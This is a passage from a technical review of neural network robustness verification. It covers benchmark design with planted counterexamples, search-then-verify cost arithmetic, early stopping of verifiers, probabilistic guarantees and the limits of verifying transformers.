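- For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed instances that basic bounds could prove, as they did for ViT, but kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% on CIFAR-100, so that a false proof would show up.
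- For ml4acopf, which concerns networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, the designers adjusted the size of the perturbation and the limit on the output according to whether PGD easily found an adversarial example. The published instances resist their simple version of PGD.

SuperSimple's scores follow from which instances the benchmark designers removed. Search looks useless if they removed everything that PGD can break, and the second stage looks useless if they removed everything that quickly computed bounds can prove. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet together, SuperSimple found 68 violations, compared with 71 for α,β-CROWN, but proved none of the 266 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On ml4acopf it found none of the six known violations, while SobolBox found three.

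Removing the violations also makes a faulty verifier harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues recall that in the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in the ViT benchmark as proved. No participant could find a counterexample, and the verdicts later turned out to be unsound.

Kaulen's tests on six image classifiers give a better idea of a natural rate, because he did not filter the test images. Subtracting the proved and timed-out shares from the share of correctly classified images leaves those with a known counterexample. As a percentage of the correctly classified images, this comes to:

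| Dataset and ε | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 13% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36% | 38% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27% | 23% |

Kaulen trained these networks to be provably robust, so ordinary networks would have far more violations. For the networks in the first row, even a perfect search would leave at least 87% of the correctly classified images to the verifier, unless some of the images whose runs timed out also have counterexamples.

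### Counterexamples built to escape a search

PGD does worst on SoundnessBench because Zhou and colleagues trained the benchmark's networks to defeat it. The training makes each network misclassify its planted points, but only narrowly. They designed the loss to stop decreasing once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because they found that a larger lead made the points easier for attacks to find.

The researchers used adversarial training to make the networks resist attack elsewhere. Its ordinary form did not work well because training a network against the newest attack often undid its resistance to earlier ones, so they kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them.

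Zhou and colleagues planted each point by moving every input by at least 98% of ε, so each point lies close to a corner of the box. A search that freezes even one input at its original value therefore cannot reach the planted point.

Complete verifiers did not easily find the counterexamples either. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN with splits on the network's units found none on five of the nine network designs, and on the others it disproved at most 17.5% of the instances on average. PyRAT found none on any design it could handle. Most runs ended without a verdict, even though the networks are small.

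Some runs ended with a false proof. Besides the errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT from their shared library, there were errors in the 2023 version of Marabou. On three of the networks, it reported 90% to 100% of the false properties as proved. Its developers suspected a fault in how it used an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

The competition has since adopted the idea. Every property in the 2025 set was false, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any "holds" result as a likely bug. The 2026 set has 60 instances and also includes true properties.

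| Tool | Violations found | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple proved 11 of the 14 true properties and found none of the violations, the opposite of its usual pattern. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, so a complete verifier can now find most of these hidden counterexamples in a few minutes. However, α,β-CROWN's developers also proposed the benchmark and may have prepared for it better than other teams could.

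Failure regions this small matter most when someone has a reason to hide a failure, or when training against PGD has removed only the failures PGD can find.

### Smith's framework

Smith's thesis combines dimension ranking with a fallback in a single program. His framework keeps a list of unverified regions, which at first contains only the full region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a region from the list and try to verify it. If it is safe, record it as safe.
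2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, split the region. Record the part that contains the counterexample as unsafe and return the other parts to the list.
3. If the verifier answers "unknown", split the region and attack each part. Record the parts in which the attack succeeds as unsafe and return the rest to the list.
4. When the list is empty, take an unsafe region and split it, to find out how much of it is safe.

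Unlike most verifiers, the framework keeps searching after it finds a counterexample. Smith wanted many adversarial examples from all over the region so that developers could use them to retrain the network.

The attack in the third step is the one-step variant that Smith used to compare rankings, the randomised fast gradient sign method (RFGSM). The original fast gradient sign method changes every input by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one gradient, but repeating it from the same point gives nearly the same result each time. RFGSM adds variety with the formula

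x' = x + ε ⊙ [ sign(∇L) ⊙ M + R ⊙ (1 − M) ].

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and R contains a random +1 or −1 for each input. The mask M is 1 for the highest-ranked inputs, which follow the gradient, and 0 for the rest, which move at random. The program then rounds the result to valid pixel values.

Suppose an image has four pixels, the gradient's signs are (+, −, +, +), and the ranking puts pixels 1 and 2 first. Every attack then raises pixel 1 and lowers pixel 2, while pixels 3 and 4 can move in four combinations. If the image has 784 pixels and half of them are random, there are 2³⁹² combinations.

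RFGSM therefore uses a ranking without holding any input dimension fixed. A poor ranking makes each attempt less likely to succeed but does not rule out any input. This is an advantage over Smith's earlier experiment, in which DLV varied only the selected dimensions at each step.

Smith ran the framework for five minutes on each dataset with three ranking rules: random order, IntelliFeature (which compares the image with class averages), and gradient size. Each cell below gives the number of adversarial examples found, then the number of regions still unverified.

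| Dataset | Inputs that follow the gradient | Random order | IntelliFeature | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 70 / 81,624 | 117 / 81,154 | 1,077 / 80,225 |
| GTSRB | 40% | 1,366 / 13,824 | 2,969 / 12,085 | 63,958 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 12 / 36,679 | 5 / 36,182 | 98,989 / 13,545 |

Gradient ranking found the most adversarial examples on every dataset. On GTSRB, the framework found adversarial examples in 15,579 regions and moved them to the unsafe list, so the single unverified region does not mean that the framework had proved the others safe.

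Every run in the table found at least five adversarial examples, and one is enough to disprove robustness over the original region, so the search had already settled the property in all nine cases, even with random order. The ranking affected how many examples Smith could collect. The unverified regions matter only to someone who wants to know which parts of the original region are safe.

Smith also tested rankings for choosing which input's range to split. In these tests, the attack ranked inputs by gradient, 70% of the inputs followed the gradient, and the region was larger. The table gives the adversarial examples found in five minutes.

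| Dataset | Widest range first | Random | Gradient ranking | IntelliFeature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12,160 | 481 | 20 | 16 |
| GTSRB | 113,822 | 98,568 | 932 | 3,623 |
| CIFAR-10 | 251,722 | 223,105 | 7,394 | 7,145 |

A ranking that identifies influential inputs is not necessarily a good guide to where a verifier should split. The rule that worked best for the attack was among the worst for splitting. Gradient ranking and IntelliFeature kept splitting the same few inputs until the ranges of those inputs were narrower than one step between pixel values. RFGSM then produced points outside the region, and the framework fell back on random points, which rarely succeeded. Splitting the widest range first delayed this problem.

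### The bottleneck in Smith's fallback

The weakest part of the framework is its verifier, which tests every valid point in a region one by one. Smith considered this feasible for fewer than a million points, but his program returns "unknown" for any region with more than about 10,000.

That limit is very low. In the MNIST test in the first of these two tables, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 256 possible values per pixel, even a black pixel has 77 permitted values. The verifier can check the 5,929 combinations for two such pixels, but not the 456,533 for three. Five give 2.7 billion, and with all 784 pixels free, the region contains at least 10¹⁴⁷⁹ images.

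Splitting cannot make up the difference. If the framework had checked 100,000 regions of 10,000 points each, it would have covered a billion images, a negligible share of the total. A few more hours would not clear the roughly 80,000 MNIST regions left after five minutes, because each split replaces one region that is far too large with two that are still far too large.

Smith recognised this and called the fallback the main bottleneck. He wanted a verifier that does less work on smaller regions, but had found only exhaustive search. Bound propagation comes close to what he needed. It handles a region in one pass however many points it contains, so it can prove large regions safe without splitting them down to a few thousand points. It also covers the values between the grid points.

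Smith designed the framework so that users can replace the verifier. If they used bound propagation as the verifier, the framework would closely resemble Charon, which Anderson and colleagues had published the year before. Both would attack a region, try to prove it safe, and split it if both steps failed. Smith's version would keep collecting adversarial examples after the first, which helps with retraining but adds time if the user only needs a verdict.

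## When is the restriction worth using, and when should a complete verifier take over?

A search that runs before a verifier adds time to every instance and saves time only when it finds a counterexample. Whether it pays depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the property is false,
- q, the chance that the search finds a counterexample if one exists,
- c, the search's running time, and
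- C, the verifier's running time.

The rule that follows is elementary arithmetic, not a published result. Going straight to the verifier takes time C. Searching first takes c, and then C only if the search fails, for an average of c + (1 − pq)·C. Searching first is therefore faster when

c < p·q·C.

A failed search also lowers the chance that the property is false, from p to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

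Suppose p = 0.3 and C = 100 seconds. A search over all the permitted inputs with q = 0.85 saves 25.5 seconds of verification on average, before subtracting its own running time. If it fails, a 6.0% chance of a violation remains. A restricted search with q = 0.4 saves 12 seconds and leaves a 20.5% chance if it fails. The restricted search is therefore the better choice only if it runs at least 13.5 seconds faster than the full one, which is impossible when the full search takes less than 13.5 seconds.

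The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, still with C = 100 seconds.

| p | Full search (q = 0.85): time saved | Remaining risk | Restricted search (q = 0.4): time saved | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.25 s | 0.8% | 2 s | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 25.5 s | 6.0% | 12 s | 20.5% |
| 0.6 | 51 s | 18.4% | 24 s | 47.4% |

The value 0.85 matches the share of α,β-CROWN's violations that SuperSimple found in the 2026 competition. The value 0.4 is an assumption, because no competition entry restricted its search.

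A user can also run the restricted search first, and the full search only if that fails. If the full search would find everything the restricted one finds, this order saves time only when the restricted search succeeds and the full search can be skipped. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 that happens 12% of the time, so the restricted search must take less than 12% as long as the full one to save time on average. PGD over five pixels is too slow because each step takes about as long as a step over all 784. A finite-difference search over ten pixels is fast enough because it needs 11 runs of the network per gradient instead of 785, or 1.4% as many.

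Whether to run the verifier after a failed search depends on how much harm an undetected violation would do. Suppose accepting a false property is as bad as losing L seconds of computing time. Running the verifier is worthwhile when the remaining risk multiplied by L exceeds C. In the example, L must exceed about 28 minutes after the full search, or 8 minutes after the restricted one. If the verifier finishes only one time in ten, these thresholds rise tenfold.

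### Unknown success rates and fast verifiers

Users rarely know q, because measuring it requires knowing which properties are false. They can estimate it by running a complete verifier on a sample of instances and calculating the fraction of the verifier's violations that the search also finds. The estimate is too high if the verifier times out on the violations that are hardest to find. It also may not hold for another network. On the planted counterexamples of *SoundnessBench*, strong attacks succeeded in 54 of 260 cases, so q was about 0.21. With p = 0.3, a failed search with that q lowers the risk only from 30% to 25%.

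Repeating a search helps less than the formula suggests. Two independent searches with q = 0.85 would reduce the risk from 30% to about 1%. But if every counterexample lies outside the restricted region, a second search of the same region will fail too.

The value of C is also uncertain. The search saves the time the verifier would have spent on the violations the search finds, which are often the easy ones. If the verifier would have found each of them in 5 seconds instead of 100, the saving in the example falls from 25.5 seconds to 1.3. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, studied three leading verifiers and noted that all three begin with an attack, so a separate search may only duplicate that step.

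Some verifiers also look for counterexamples while they split. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents a method that first visits the branches that seem most likely to contain one. A strictly greedy order can keep the verifier in the wrong part of the tree, so a second version sometimes tries less promising branches. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search for the same purpose. If the property holds, the verifier has to close every branch, whatever the order.

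### How the answer changes with the task

Restricting the search has little benefit when you have white-box access to an ordinary image classifier. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the pixels, so the restriction lowers q and barely changes c. The full search should come first. It is usually worth running even when few properties are false. With p = 0.13, q = 0.85 and C = 100 seconds, it saves time on average if it takes less than 11 seconds.

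Black-box access reverses this, because estimating a gradient by finite differences takes one more query for each extra input. If both searches take the same number of steps, and q is 0.4 for ten pixels and 0.85 for all 784, the restricted search finds about 34 times as many violations per query. The verifiers described so far need the network's weights. If the owner doesn't supply them, these verifiers can't take over after a failed search, and the property stays undecided.

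For a network with few inputs, a user can often run the verifier without a separate search first. SuperSimple's search disproved 38 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, so pq is about 0.2. If the verifier takes two seconds, a separate search must take less than 0.4 seconds to be worth running. Restricting the search from five inputs to two or three can help very little.

The rule doesn't apply when the goal is to collect failures for retraining, as Smith's was. The useful measure then is the number of distinct failures found per hour. A verifier is unnecessary until the developer wants to know whether retraining worked. Restriction has a disadvantage here too, because a network retrained on examples that all change the same few pixels may still fail when other pixels change.

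Safety assurance needs a proof, or at least a clear statement that there is none. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the property, so the complete verifier should run after every such search, unless quickly computed bounds have already proved the property. The restriction then affects only how soon a counterexample is found. If the property itself allows only some inputs to vary, the verifier needs to cover only those inputs.

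### The order of escalation

The calculations suggest four steps, of which the first is optional.

| Step | Stop if | Go on when |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted search | It finds a counterexample | It has used its budget, or its expected saving is too small to start |
| Full search | It finds a counterexample | New starting points no longer lower the margin |
| Incomplete bounds on the full region | The lower bound is positive | The bound is zero or negative |
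| Complete verifier | It returns "holds" or "violated" | It reaches its limit on time or memory; report "undecided" |

The second and third steps can change places. Let b be the chance that the incomplete method proves a true property, and d its running time. Searching first is faster on average when

pq / c > (1 − p)·b / d.

With p = 0.3, q = 0.85 and b = 1/3, the search settles 25.5% of instances and the bounds settle 23.3%, so the faster of the two should usually go first. If nearly all the properties hold, the bounds should go first unless they take much longer.

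NNV follows a similar order, with more stages between the search and the exact analysis. A stage that almost never succeeds only adds delay, and Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's developers choose the first intermediate stage for each benchmark based on the size of the network and its input.

A user who has already verified a restricted region can sometimes reuse that work. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban save the subproblems that branch and bound produced for one subset of inputs, and start a query on another subset from those subproblems instead of from the undivided problem. The verifier must bound them again, because the new query permits different inputs. Reusing the subproblems usually speeds up verification but can slow it down when there are too many of them, so their program reuses them selectively.

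### Predicting when a verifier will fail

Network size is a poor guide to C. Tjeng and colleagues measured average verification times for MNIST networks with ε = 0.1. The first two networks in the table have the same architecture but were trained differently.

| Network | ReLUs | Ambiguous ReLUs | Wrong classes ruled out early, of 9 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
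| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064. The number of ambiguous ReLUs and the number of classes left to check explain more of the difference than the total number of ReLUs does, but they can be counted only after the verifier has computed some bounds.

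Kaulen and colleagues therefore make their prediction while the verifier runs. Every 10 seconds, a random forest of 200 decision trees estimates whether the run will finish within its 600-second limit. The forest uses some values that stay fixed throughout the run, including the first bounds, the number of ambiguous ReLUs and the lowest margin that the initial attack reached. It also uses values that change, such as the current bounds, the number of branches and the share of branches already proved. If the forest predicts a timeout with at least 99% confidence, the program stops the run and records "unknown".

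The researchers simulated this rule on recorded runs of α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, using up to 11 benchmarks per tool. On average it used 36% of the original running time and solved almost as many instances. Among runs that lasted beyond the first 10 seconds, it stopped 84% of those that would have timed out and 5% of those that would have finished.

Early stopping can save a lot of time because unsolved instances can take up most of a verifier's running time. On the vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN spent 41.9 GPU hours on 500 instances and solved 251. The other 249 ran for 600 seconds each, for a total of 41.5 hours, or 99% of the time. Early stopping cut the total to 1.9 hours, and the verifier still solved all 251. The worst loss was on a small convolutional MNIST network, where early stopping reduced the number of solved instances from 979 to 969 and saved only 20% of the time.

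These savings depend on earlier runs. The researchers trained a separate set of forests for each verifier and benchmark, using full-length runs on four fifths of the instances to predict the remaining fifth. The method therefore suits someone verifying many images on one network, and offers little to someone with a single property. Stopping early frees time for other instances but proves nothing about the one stopped, so the risk that remained after the failed search is unchanged.

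One could also use that time to try a different tool. König, Bosman, Hoos and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers and found that they complement one another. One of their measures is the Shapley value, a tool's average contribution over every possible order of adding the tools to a portfolio. Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 6 and tool B solves instances 5 to 9. A adds six instances if it comes first and four if it comes second, so its value is 5. B's value is 4. A tool with a low total can still have a high value if it solves instances that the others can't.

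On the 2026 competition's benchmark of hard certified-training instances, NeuralSAT solved 20 of the 60 instances, with 16 proofs and four violations. SuperSimple proved nothing but found 11 violations. Together they would have solved at least 27, still fewer than the 38 that α,β-CROWN solved. Running two tools in parallel uses twice the hardware, so a portfolio is most useful when the user can predict which tool suits an instance or stop the one that isn't making progress. König and colleagues found that most verifiers do not support networks without ReLUs, so there are fewer tools to choose from for those networks.

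### Probabilistic guarantees for larger networks

When no complete verifier can finish, a user can settle for a guarantee that allows some chance of error. Randomised smoothing does this by changing the classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input dimension, runs the original network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. If the network assigns the same class to noisy copies of x with probability at least a, where a is more than ½, the smoothed classifier returns that class everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

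σ·Φ⁻¹(a).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose σ = 0.25 and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class. With 99.9% confidence, a is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. The guarantee holds when all the inputs vary and needs only the network's outputs, so it also works with black-box access.

A randomized smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and does not show that the original network is robust. The certified radius may also be too small for the property in question. For a 784-pixel image, the largest ℓ∞ box inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.62 has an ε of only 0.022. The ball does not cover changing even one pixel from black to white, an ℓ2 distance of 1.

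Conformal methods instead give a guarantee about randomly drawn inputs. Suppose a user draws 999 inputs from the region, and the lowest margin among them is 0.2. Another input from the same distribution then has a margin of at least 0.2 with probability at least 99.9%, averaged over all the draws. This holds for a network of any size or structure. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV and n2v both offer conformal methods, and that NNV's method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

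A conformal guarantee suits random sensor noise with a known distribution much better than deliberate attack, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random. In high dimensions, random draws may almost never hit a region even if it is quite wide. For example, a box that spans 98% of every pixel's range in a 784-pixel image fills only about one part in 7.6 million of the full region. If the network failed everywhere in that box, 999 random draws would almost certainly miss it, while an attacker might find it easily.

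### How far verification of transformers has come

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size, largely because of attention. An attention layer scores each token, or piece of the input, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight depends on every score.

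*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given a range for each score, it finds the lowest possible value of a weighted sum of the softmax outputs. The minimum always occurs with each score at one end of its range. The method sorts the tokens by coefficient, sets the scores with the smallest coefficients to their upper limits and the others to their lower limits, and tries every cut-off between the two groups. For 128 tokens, this means 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸.

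For example, take two tokens with coefficients 0 and 1, whose exponentiated scores each range from 1 to 3. The three candidates give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, so the minimum is 1/4, which occurs when the first token's exponentiated score is 3 and the second's is 1.

The table shows the share of correctly classified MNIST images that two methods proved robust on small attention models. CROWN is the linear bound propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

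| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two digits | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gain is large with two digits, but most images remain unproved with all ten. The method solves the softmax step exactly only if the scores can vary independently. They can't in a real network, so the final bound is still loose. Branch and bound can recover some of the lost information, but it took 268 to 395 seconds per trial on selected small attention blocks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that exact methods do not scale to dense softmax attention.

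Memory is also a limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard bound-propagation programs must fit all their weight and bounding matrices on one GPU. They adapt two techniques from large-model training to spread these matrices over several GPUs. This allows for larger networks but does not in itself tighten the bounds.

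*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models as large as GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method checks whether small changes to the model's internal representation of a text can alter the predicted next token. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples. Its bounds include a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 because 1.5 had produced unsound results. With a multiplier of 2, they found no contradictions in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

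That is weaker than a proof, since it relies on searches that failed to find a contradiction. Such a small radius also doesn't cover replacing one word with another. For a change to a single token, one can instead test all 50,257 possible replacements, which gives a complete answer for that position. Testing every combination at two positions takes 2.5 billion runs, and at 20 positions about 10⁹⁴.

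### Reporting an undecided result

An "unknown" result is more useful if the user records why the verifier returned it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers on neural network code with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first few seconds because many tools rejected the instance. An instance that timed out might be solved with a longer limit, but one that was rejected needs a different tool. Almost all the incorrect verdicts also came within seconds, so fast answers should be checked with a second tool.

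The lowest margin the search found and the best lower bound the verifier proved are worth reporting together, because the true minimum lies between them. A useful record might read: "The result is undecided for changes of up to 0.1 to all 784 pixels. PGD with 100 random starts reached a margin of 0.12. The verifier proved a lower bound of −0.05 before its 600-second limit." If a verifier has also proved that the property holds on a restricted region, the record should list the inputs that could vary and keep that result separate from the undecided one for the full region.

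The share of branches a verifier has closed is a poor substitute for these two numbers. Branches differ in size, so closing 90% of them may leave most of the region unproved, and a single open branch can contain a counterexample.

If some cases in a test set remain undecided, the robust share can only be given as a range. Early stopping can widen this range, so the report should state the stopping rule as well as the time limit. It should include an estimate of the remaining risk, such as the 6.0% in the example, only with the evidence for p and q.
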